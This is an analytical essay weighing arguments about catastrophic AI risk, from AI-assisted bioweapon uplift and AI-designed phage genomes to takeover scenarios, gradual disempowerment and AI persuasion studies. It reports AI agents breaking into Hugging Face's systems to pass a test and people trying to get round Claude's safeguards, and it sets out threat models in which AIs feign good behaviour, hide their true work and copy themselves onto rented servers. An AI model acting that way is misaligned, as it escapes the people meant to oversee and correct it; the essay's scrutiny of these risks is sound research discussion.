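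In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue more broadly that critics lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The scientists accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but say that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

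The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves one task that the organisers had expected to be hard, which supports Jia and colleagues. But fewer than 7 per cent of the group without AI completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, with a laboratory provided, and a real attack has more steps. The two sides mainly disagree about how much expert judgement the easiest dangerous project requires, and the public evidence can't settle this, partly because nobody responsible would publish the details.

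Another trial with better models would help more than further argument. Nobody appears to have published one as of early November 2026, so the best evidence on novices comes from models more than a year old.

### Viruses designed by a language model

For experts, the most striking result comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The team started from a well-studied natural virus with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA.

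The models produced thousands of candidates, from which the team selected 302. The team managed to build 285, and 16 of those worked (5.6 per cent). All 16 infected the intended target, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and nearly all infected one related strain. None grew in the other six strains. The genomes were 93 to 99 per cent similar to their nearest natural relatives, and those most similar were the most likely to work.

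The models had clearly learned something about what makes a genome function. The team tested 42 genomes that each had between 25 and 50 changes affecting their proteins. Almost none should have worked if the changes had been random, but 11 did. In another experiment, a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses failed. Neither experiment shows how well skilled biologists would have done without the models, so the study demonstrates a new ability but does not measure uplift.

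Designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic would be much harder. The virus that causes Covid-19 has a genome more than five times as long, and a dangerous virus would also have to infect people, spread between them and survive their immune response. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing in the laboratory that it worked.

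In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (2026), Patrick Cai, who works on synthetic genomes at Manchester, called the study an important milestone. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the security risk was lower than with ordinary chatbots, because so few designs work and somebody has to test each one. His argument is stronger for the human viruses people fear than for the designs in the study. A good laboratory can routinely test 285 designs on harmless bacteria, but testing hundreds of human viruses in secret would be slow and dangerous for the attackers. Walsh writes that a mail-order laboratory sent the viruses back in test tubes, which makes the process sound easier than it was, because King and colleagues had to assemble the genomes and find out which ones worked.

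As a precaution, the designers also left human viruses out of Evo's training data, which makes misuse harder. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) states that Evo therefore cannot generate such viruses, but that is too strong, because someone with the model and enough expertise can put some of the missing data back. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people and restored a modest ability to predict how one of them evades immunity.

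General-purpose AI agents may matter more to experts than any single design. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that these agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts try and refine far more designs than before. No trial has tested this claim, though one has been run on novices. According to METR's post, a trial with experts would be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the goal is something nobody has made.

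### What the developers conclude about their own models

AI companies run private tests that outsiders mostly cannot repeat, so their conclusions fill some of this gap. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is a weaker conclusion than finding that the models do help, and it is consistent with the novice trial, which used models from the same three companies.

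Anthropic judges help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones, which it fears most and for which its threshold is called CB-2. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea. Cum transformă inteligența artificială viitorul războaielor*, a Romanian retelling of an article in The Telegraph, reports that Anthropic made a similar admission in September.

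Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and interpreted the results itself. It has a commercial reason to find that a model falls below the threshold, since crossing it could delay a release or restrict sales. Sceptics suspect that it also gains from making its products sound powerful. An admission that a model could help attackers is probably more credible than a reassurance, but a test that an independent group can repeat is better evidence than either.

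According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's September threat report described researchers using Claude to try to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and to adapt bird flu to mammals. It said that some hid their purpose or tried to get round the safeguards. This shows that trained people want AI's help with risky work, but it does not show that they meant to build a weapon, or how much further they got with Claude than they would have alone.

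### The Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, presented a scenario at the Munich Security Conference. In Adevărul's summary, a fictional group called Kill-9 hides behind a new company with permits to order synthetic genetic material and uses AI to help make a respiratory virus far more dangerous. By the time a vaccine arrives, just over a year after the first outbreak, more than 850 million people have caught the virus and 60 million have died. The researchers involved concluded that the threat was realistic and highly plausible given present and near-future capabilities.

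The deaths in the scenario are not evidence about AI, because they follow from the authors' choices about how deadly the virus would be and how fast it would spread. The figures, such as 54,712 cases and 821 deaths at one stage, are precise enough to look like a health ministry's records. Most importantly, the authors assume the uplift that Active Site's trial tried to measure. They suppose that such a small team would once have needed years of experiments and that AI has removed this obstacle.

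The researchers' view that the scenario is plausible is some evidence, as a forecast would be. But experts expected the novice trial to find a much larger effect than it did, which is a reason to treat their impressions of AI and biology with care. Even if every assumption were right, the catastrophe in the scenario would kill less than 1 per cent of humanity.

An exercise like this is better at testing defences. Officials can learn from it how long they might take to notice an outbreak or declare an emergency, and those delays matter whether the virus comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature. The organisers left out how the group would release the virus, in case a real group copied the method. That was sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check a step that the scenario's plausibility depends on.

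## Judging whether a superhuman agent differs from a weapon

In the scenario presented in Munich, a fictional group of people chose the aim and AI helped with the work. The main reply to the weapons claim is that a capable enough AI could itself be the attacker, with no people in charge, in which case existing weapons are only things it might use.

### What an agent can do that a weapon cannot

A weapon needs someone to use it, and a warhead cannot respond to being locked away. An agent has an aim and chooses how to pursue it, so if its way is blocked, it can look for another way in, persuade somebody who has a key, or try a different means. It can also acquire weapons it did not start with.

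The argument depends on an AI coming into conflict with people, and the usual reason given is that control of resources helps with almost any aim. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they would be rivals if both projects might fail for lack of energy.

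It also needs an AI that would win the conflict. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises the abilities that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) says such an AI might have. The AI could do research that improves AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune, and plan well enough that nobody notices in time. It could also invent weapons that are cheap, quick to build and stronger than any army. Only this last ability would produce new weapons. People already do the other things, and the AI would win by doing them better than its opponents.

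In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect people to lose to a superintelligence as easily as the best chess players lose to modern programs. They argue that the AI, like the one in Bostrom's paper clip story, would need no malice to do harm, because it would want the resources people need to live.

The line between weapons and agents is not sharp. A heat-seeking missile adjusts to its target's movements, and NotPetya spread through companies without anyone steering it. Grace describes a range of systems that begins with a thermostat. A smarter thermostat might also open and close the windows, and a far more capable system might buy research or build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The more means a system can find and use, the stronger the case against the weapons claim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and used many more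 than a missile can, but far fewer than Bostrom lists.

A reader of the magazine Persuasion objected to a warning that people control today's most dangerous weapons but that superintelligence "would upend this". He thought the warning gave world leaders nothing tangible to work with, because nobody can say where they must stop. That is a serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty, but the warning could still be true.

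Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that even a superintelligence could take over the world, because intelligence is not omnipotence. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI would only have to be better than its human opponents. It compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should consider what the animal could do in a year. It also asks readers to imagine a world with a billion robots, where AI runs armies, laboratories and the media.

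We know what tiger cubs become because people have watched many grow up, but nobody has watched an AI grow into that position. The AI in the imagined world also starts with most of the access it would need. The reply gives good reasons to think a better-than-human AI with that much access would be dangerous, but much weaker reasons to think it could get the access by itself.

### Human-level AI in very large numbers

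Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to Clearer Thinking, now works at Anthropic on its policy for scaling up AI responsibly. His argument assumes only an AI that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run a great many copies:

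copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × 31.5 million seconds)

Compute here means the number of basic arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the same compute could run about 317 million copies for a year.

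That would be more than 1,000 times Google's staff, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently, so their number might soon reach billions. He writes that "we've got a civilization-level problem" if a population like that sets out to disempower humanity.

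The answer depends heavily on the formula's inputs. A 2025 estimate put the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. With that number, the formula gives about 160,000 copies, closer to the staff of one large technology company than to the population of a continent.

| Compute to train | Compute per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
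| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹² | 16 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

### Checking the inputs

Karnofsky took his framework from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would require. His training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036. It is also only around the 30th percentile of the requirement estimated by one of the report's methods, so by that method the true requirement is probably higher. The more computing power training requires, the later the first human-level system would arrive, and the more copies of it could run from the start.

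The computing power needed to run a model is easier to check, because companies now run large models all day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the amount of text that OpenAI's GPT-5 could process in a day with the amount a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. It estimates that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks the model can already do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

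Epoch AI's figures imply that one such worker uses between 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range, so on this evidence he did not underestimate the computing each copy needs. *Compute as People* reaches a compatible result by another method, estimating that an H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about an hour of expert work in half an hour. Both estimates cover only tasks that models can already do. If a worker instead needs as much computing as a human brain, and the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same OpenAI hardware could run only about 100,000 workers.

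Another difficulty is that the two inputs tend to rise together, because a model trained with more compute is usually larger and so needs more compute to run. If training compute grows 2,000-fold from the 2025 estimate and the compute needed to run each copy grows 45-fold from 10¹⁴, the formula gives about 7 million copies, compared with 317 million if only training compute grows.

The formula also treats computing power as a fixed amount that is used up over one year, but a company owns chips that keep working. If the training run took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies as the formula estimates. Together, these uncertainties leave a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies, and neither end is absurd.

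Counting copies of an AI also overstates what they can achieve. *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, another reply to Dean Ball, describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of a superintelligence think at ten times human speed. In one day they would do 100,000 days of work, or about 274 years. But 100,000 people thinking for a day cannot do everything that one person could do in 274 years, because many steps in research depend on the result of the previous one.

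### Could people switch the copies off?

AI workers without bodies would run on servers, which people could unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for AIs seeking power but doubts that it would stop them. He expects they would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, as people do before a revolution, and wait until they could act together. Meanwhile, they would need somewhere safe to operate. They could use money, threats or promises to recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. They could also exploit security flaws in a company's systems to make it appear that they were doing useful work while they did something else.

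He thinks restricting AI to a few machines would not remove the danger. A single AI that broke out could copy itself onto rented hardware and face little competition for it. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

All of this is possible, and parts of it have become easier to believe since 2022, because this year's break-ins show that agents can get into systems nobody gave them access to. The weak point is the assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky stipulates that they cooperate against humanity "for some weird reason", because he wants to ask only whether they would win. But he also relies on this stipulation to answer the objection that rival AIs would balance one another. He says that if the AIs had shared goals, only the total resources of AIs and humans would matter.

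Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face. But they came from one developer and were taking the same test, so we can learn little from them about whether systems from competing companies, with different training and owners, would side with one another.

### Losing control without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could lead to disaster without anyone attacking anyone, a process they call gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their account. AI first replaces human workers and later takes over economic decisions, until people hardly matter to production. AI-generated material comes to shape culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Government becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, without working democratic control. These institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and at some point the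 change becomes effectively irreversible.

A convenient use of AI could become irreversible. In a hypothetical example, a country lets AI run its tax office, which works well. Twenty years later, the officials who knew how to do the job have retired, the tax code has grown too complicated for people to apply, and switching the system off would leave pensions unpaid. Parliament still has the legal power to take the office back, but doing so gets harder every year. If the same thing happened in the army, the courts and the banks, people would keep formal authority but have little real control.

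This version does not require any system to have a bad aim, since each could be doing roughly what its owner asked. It also falls outside the weapons claim, because it requires no bomb or pathogen and guarding the physical means of killing would not prevent it. The result would still be existential in the wider sense, like Bostrom's false utopia.

Jedlička objects that people in such scenarios behave like onlookers. The scenarios assume that each loss of influence only makes the next more likely, whereas new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents include skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and American film writers have already bargained over the use of AI. The European Union, China and the United States also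 regulate AI differently, so he doubts that the same loss of influence would happen everywhere.

He also describes a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of transformative AI becomes strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. Widespread belief that AI will disempower people might therefore prevent that outcome.

Jedlička is right that a scenario without conflict leaves out something important, but his historical examples are less reassuring than they look. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and the looms stayed. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate revolt to some extent, since they assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would contain it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in their scenario employers no longer do. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the danger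 is hardest to see. Jedlička himself allows that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order and that the gradual path might continue for a long time before anything interrupted it.

### The premises and Grace's objections

All three versions depend on capability, aims, access and a failure of human response, but they need different things under each heading.

| Premise | A superhuman agent | Many human-level copies | Gradual handover |
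|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Far better than people at strategy, research and persuasion | As good as a skilled remote worker, in vast numbers | Good enough to replace people in most institutions |
| Bad aims | Aims that conflict with human survival | Such aims, shared by a great many systems | None needed in any one system |
| Access | Gains money, allies and machines from a weak start | Secures servers that people cannot shut down | People grant it |
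| Human response | Too late or too weak | Too late or too weak | People keep handing over power while they could still stop |

Grace objects to the usual argument for extinction by superhuman AI, and her objections apply most directly to the left-hand column. On capability, she doubts that human power comes mainly from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may spend all day getting a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans because he has inherited the work of millions of people. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians. On this view, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society.

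This is a strong objection to the idea that one clever machine could quickly invent what it needs to win. It is a much weaker objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs would be a society of their own. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity has written. She adds that they should be compared with people who have AI tools, since a hostile agent that designs things quickly has less of an advantage over an engineer whose software does the same.

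Her objections about aims begin with what it means for a system to have an aim. A machine that relentlessly maximised a single quantity would have reason to take control of everything. But a household robot might tidy up reliably by following a huge number of simple rules, without ever looking for strange new ways to tidy. Buyers may well prefer machines like that, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. Even a system with real goals may care only about the near future, like someone trying to win a timed game of chess, who has no reason to spend the time getting rich.

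An AI's values also don't have to match ours perfectly. People's values differ, and the world survives that. Grace points out that image generators trained on many photographs rarely produce a face without a nose, and suggests that AI might learn human values about as accurately. She recognises a limit to the comparison. An AI might understand what its trainers want and pretend to share it, which a face generator has no reason to do.

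Part of her argument is now dated. In one of the futures she sketched in 2022, demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world, but companies have since built and sold agents in large numbers. Her point about short-term goals has held up better, since the agents at Hugging Face showed no sign of planning decades ahead. They still attacked a company to get a passing mark, so short-term goals offer some protection against an AI seeking world power, but not against one doing serious harm in pursuit of a small goal.

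On access, Grace notes that power in a modern society depends on money, rights, allies and trust. An AI system owns nothing, and the wages for its work go to its owner. People may reasonably avoid giving important jobs to a system whose values they cannot check. Part of her evidence that intelligence does not guarantee power is that "MENSA isn't a major force in the world". Karnofsky would answer that an AI can hire, deceive or threaten people who do have money and rights. The objection hardly applies to the gradual version, in which people give AI systems access themselves.

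Grace also questions whether people would respond too late. Feedback loops, including AI that improves AI, can be slow, and technology has long helped to improve technology without causing explosive progress. If AI did only a small fraction of the world's thinking for several decades, and spent most of that on assigned tasks, people would get a lot of experience handling its attempts to gain power. If 1 per cent of 160,000 copies went wrong, for instance, 1,600 would be working against their operators.

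Her most memorable objection is that the argument for extinction also applies to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's, have abilities no individual has, and seek power. Corporations cause harm, but hardly anyone expects them to cause human extinction. The obvious reply is that they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Grace says that the argument then has to mention this difference. That seems fair, and the argument can include it. A company whose workers and managers were all AI systems would lack that internal check, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

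Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Simple arithmetic supports her doubt. If each of the four premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 66 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, it would have a 24 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and the total risk would be higher than the risk from a single version of the argument, since any one of the three versions would be enough. But to be very confident of disaster, someone would have to be very confident in every step of at least one version.

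### When "it would find a way" is a fair inference

Yudkowsky and Soares use a chess analogy to answer the question of how exactly an AI would win. A person playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, because predicting the program's moves would require playing as well as it does.

The inference is sound in chess. The Elo system, which ranks players by their results, even puts numbers on it:

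expected score of the stronger player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player who is 400 Elo rating points ahead of an opponent can expect 91 per cent of the total score, and one who is 800 ahead can expect 99 per cent. A spectator could therefore use the ratings to forecast the result without being able to predict the moves.

The forecast works because the ratings are based on many earlier games, played under fixed rules and with equal starting forces. There are no earlier conflicts between AI and humanity to learn from, and the rules of such a conflict are partly unknown. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that chaotic systems limit what even a superintelligence can foresee, so some of the conflict would be unpredictable to anyone. The starting forces might also be very unequal. Stockfish with only a king cannot beat a beginner, because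 a lone king cannot give checkmate. In discussing money, rights and trust, Grace is in effect arguing that AI starts with very few pieces.

David Manheim argues in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that people can follow most superhuman chess afterwards, even when the style looks alien. He thinks other domains may allow abilities that people could never understand, but chess programs do not show this. They support the prediction that an AI would use known kinds of moves better than we do, more than the prediction that it would discover moves nobody has imagined.

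The chess analogy explains why the lack of a detailed plan is weak evidence against the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. According to the law and security site Lawfare, the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open include whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed.

The appeal to unknown methods is untestable if any result can be made to fit it. When a sceptic names an obstacle, the reply is that a superintelligence would get round it. If a future AI tries and fails, the reply is that it was not intelligent enough. "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes this complaint in its title. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the essay among the critiques of the book. Sceptics can make the same mistake by saying that people would always find a way to stop a superintelligence.

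The claim is testable only if it names the task, the AI's starting resources and the opposition it faces before anyone sees the result. Claims about hacking can already be tested this way. Models have repeatedly completed simulated attacks that earlier models failed, so it is now reasonable to expect the next model to break into a small, weakly defended network, even if nobody can say which flaw it will use. There is no comparable record for well-defended power grids, and no record at all for taking over a country. Those who are worried can reply that humanity might not survive long enough to compile one. That is a good reason to take precautions early, but it doesn't make the probability any less uncertain.

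Karnofsky's argument is hard to test against the record of AI incidents. He expected AI systems to cause scattered trouble without the world giving up AI, and several such incidents have happened this year. But he also expected most hostile AIs to behave well while they waited, so a quiet year would have fitted his argument too. A better test would be to give models from rival companies a safe chance to conspire against their operators. It would count against him if they reliably reported one another, while reliable cooperation would be evidence for his strangest assumption, that AIs would work together against humans.

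## Judging how far intelligence turns into power

Sceptics have a strong argument against the prediction that a superintelligence would find a way to win: intelligence alone cannot overcome some obstacles. An AI could reason far better than any person and still have to wait for an experiment to finish, or lack the money to start one. Sceptics who argue this way can accept almost any forecast of how intelligent AI will become and still doubt that it could take over.

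### Ball's case against takeover

Dean Ball's 2026 essay *2023*, about ideas he formed three years earlier, sets out this case. Ball fully expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a more intelligent system finds better patterns or needs less data to find them. He distinguishes this from knowledge. Ball thinks he would beat Aristotle in a modern physics or biology test, although Aristotle was surely more intelligent. He also doubts that a baby raised by Aristotle would go on to invent all of modern science, even if it grew up to have an IQ of 1,000.

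The child would mostly lack the results of experiments. Ball gives the example of a dry planet with mountains that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He argues that no intelligence, however great, could work out from a map exactly where the rivers and lakes will be in 50 years any faster than the natural process. Other knowledge exists but is hard to get. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has secrets that Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish, and some of its know-how is spread across so many employees that none of them has all of it.

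Ball concludes that taking over the world involves too many steps that require capital, depend on systems that are hard to predict, call for hidden knowledge or run into human oversight. He thinks the combination of these obstacles would make a misaligned AI fail even if nobody had built safeguards against it. He does expect malicious people to do serious harm with AI, some of it perhaps catastrophic.

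The planet is a weak comparison, because a takeover would not require anything so precise. One of Ball's readers points out that in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of AI takeover, the AI relies on ordinary political manoeuvring, factory building and bioweapons. The reader adds that people build the machines that make advanced chips even though the knowledge is scattered, and that an AI able to do every job in the economy could build them too. The reader therefore wants Ball to say which jobs AI will never be able to do, which seems fair.

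Three of Ball's four obstacles also mainly cause delay. An AI could save money, run experiments and collect secrets over many years, and the delay protects people only if they notice and act. Human oversight therefore matters most, and Ball himself describes how it might weaken. He imagines a future Claude so embedded in America's infrastructure and large organisations that people can hardly picture life without it, and says nobody knows how much harder it would then be to align its successor. An AI in that position would already handle a great deal of money and inside knowledge, so Ball's argument is much weaker against it than against an AI that starts with nothing.

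### What chaos prevents

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives Ball's point about prediction a firmer basis. It defines a chaotic system as one in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Weather is the standard example. Forecasts by computer simulation are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guesses based on the historical record for that place and time of year.

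AI Impacts also uses the example of pinball. When a ball hits a round post, a small error in predicting where it strikes becomes a larger error in predicting where it goes next. If each bounce multiplies the error by *k*, an initial error ε becomes ε × *k*ⁿ after *n* bounces. Setting this equal to some larger size *L* and taking logarithms gives the number of bounces before the error reaches that size:

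n = ln(L ÷ ε) ÷ ln k

Suppose an observer knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, and each bounce multiplies the error by five. The error reaches 10 centimetres after ln(10⁹) ÷ ln 5, or about 13 bounces. With an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, it would reach 10 centimetres after about four. Measuring a million times more accurately therefore adds fewer than nine bounces. Quantum uncertainty limits how accurate the measurement can be, so greater intelligence cannot extend the forecast indefinitely.

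Chaos rules out plans that depend on long, detailed predictions. No AI could make one small change today and rely on it to produce a particular coup in ten years. But the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not, which is why anyone can forecast that January will be colder than July in London.

Plans can also work without long-range prediction if errors are corrected along the way. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* point out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it rather than predicting a whole game. In the example above, a player who could bring the error back to one millimetre after every bounce would never face an error of more than five millimetres. Farmers and builders similarly prepare for whatever weather comes.

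An agent can make such corrections only while it has access to the system. One commenter says that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses its influence over it. A less intelligent agent can undo the first one's work if it observes and reacts more quickly. Chaos is therefore a better reason to expect that people could stop an AI if they had cut it off than if they had left it connected.

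Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence might be unable to predict their responses. Such unpredictability could limit precise control of one person over a long period. It protects less against ordinary persuasion, because people persuade one another without predicting anyone's exact thoughts.

### Molecular nanotechnology

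Ball says he would support a ban on AI development if an AI could go from today's knowledge to working molecular nanotechnology almost instantly. Molecular nanotechnology means machines about the size of large molecules that build things by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. It is the best-known candidate for a new kind of weapon, since such machines might copy themselves and would not need ordinary factories.

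According to Ball, Yudkowsky has repeatedly described how a superintelligence might gain power, including in a 2023 article for TIME. The AI would work out a sequence of DNA or a similar molecule, use it to start building nanotechnology, and then use the nanotechnology to take over the world. Laboratories already make DNA to order, so an AI confined to the internet could begin by emailing an order to one of them.

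Chemists have disputed for decades whether the machines are possible. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that a device placing single atoms would need several "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction takes place and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins to a plan. Smalley answered in 2003 that the cell's machines work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's kind of manufacturing would be.

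Smalley's first objection applies only to designs with fingers. Drexler's reply shows that some molecular machines are possible, but the ones he has in mind would have to do much more than those in cells. Ball's objection applies even if Drexler was right about the chemistry, because somebody would still have to test the designs. Most of King and colleagues' AI-designed viruses failed when built, although the team started from a well-studied natural one. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but getting an unfamiliar technology right with almost no testing is far harder.

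The wider argument for danger does not depend on nanotechnology. Neither Karnofsky's vast numbers of human-level AIs nor a gradual handover of institutions would need it. But without it, a hostile AI would have to act much more slowly and would depend for longer on human workers, power stations and supply chains. It would have to keep people cooperating, or at least unaware, until robots could replace them. The dispute over nanotechnology therefore matters most for claims that a takeover would happen too fast for anyone to respond.

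### Capability and power in the normal-technology debate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make another sceptical argument that centres on human cooperation. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they trace people's power to accumulated tools and knowledge rather than to biology, so a capable system does not automatically have power.

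Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable without limit. They argue that loss of control requires AI to turn its capability into power and then use that power against people. They say that those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, and so concentrate on giving AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather work on keeping power away from it. They propose methods from ordinary engineering, such as giving each system only the access it needs, auditing and monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They leave military AI out of their discussion of arms races, which is a large omission because armies have the most dangerous equipment to hand over to AI.

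*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because institutions are hard to reform, even when the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the group behind AI 2027, which includes Scott Alexander. It argues that the most aggressive users of a technology determine how quickly it gains influence, and that the most important users will be AI companies, governments and armies. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, but many doctors simply began using ChatGPT. The two sides disagree about how common this is. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors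 used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

The reply also argues that controls designed for weak opponents fail against strong ones. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal, but not a determined national intelligence agency. The AI Futures Project therefore values such controls mainly while AI is still near human level.

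This year's break-ins support parts of both arguments. AISI stopped its misbehaving agents soon after the alarm, so ordinary controls can work on current systems. But OpenAI kept testing after its first warning, as one would expect an aggressive user of AI to do.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, objects that AI's impacts can be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Recursive self-improvement would be the clearest way for AI to break with the past. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because it would not remove the external limits. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

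They also made a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at these tasks. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit on forecasting at the level of professional pundits, before researchers identified superforecasters who did better.

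Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misreads them, since they are comparing AI with people who have good tools, including AI, so both sides can improve. This comparison is sensible when the tools are reliable, but it is less reassuring when people are trying to control the AI that advises them, because they might have no independent way to check what it tells them.

### Can AI out-persuade experts?

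Persuasion is one of the more direct routes from skill to power, since an AI with no money or body could persuade people to give it money and do physical work for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online.

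In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The team compared their changes in opinion with those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

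The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
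|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
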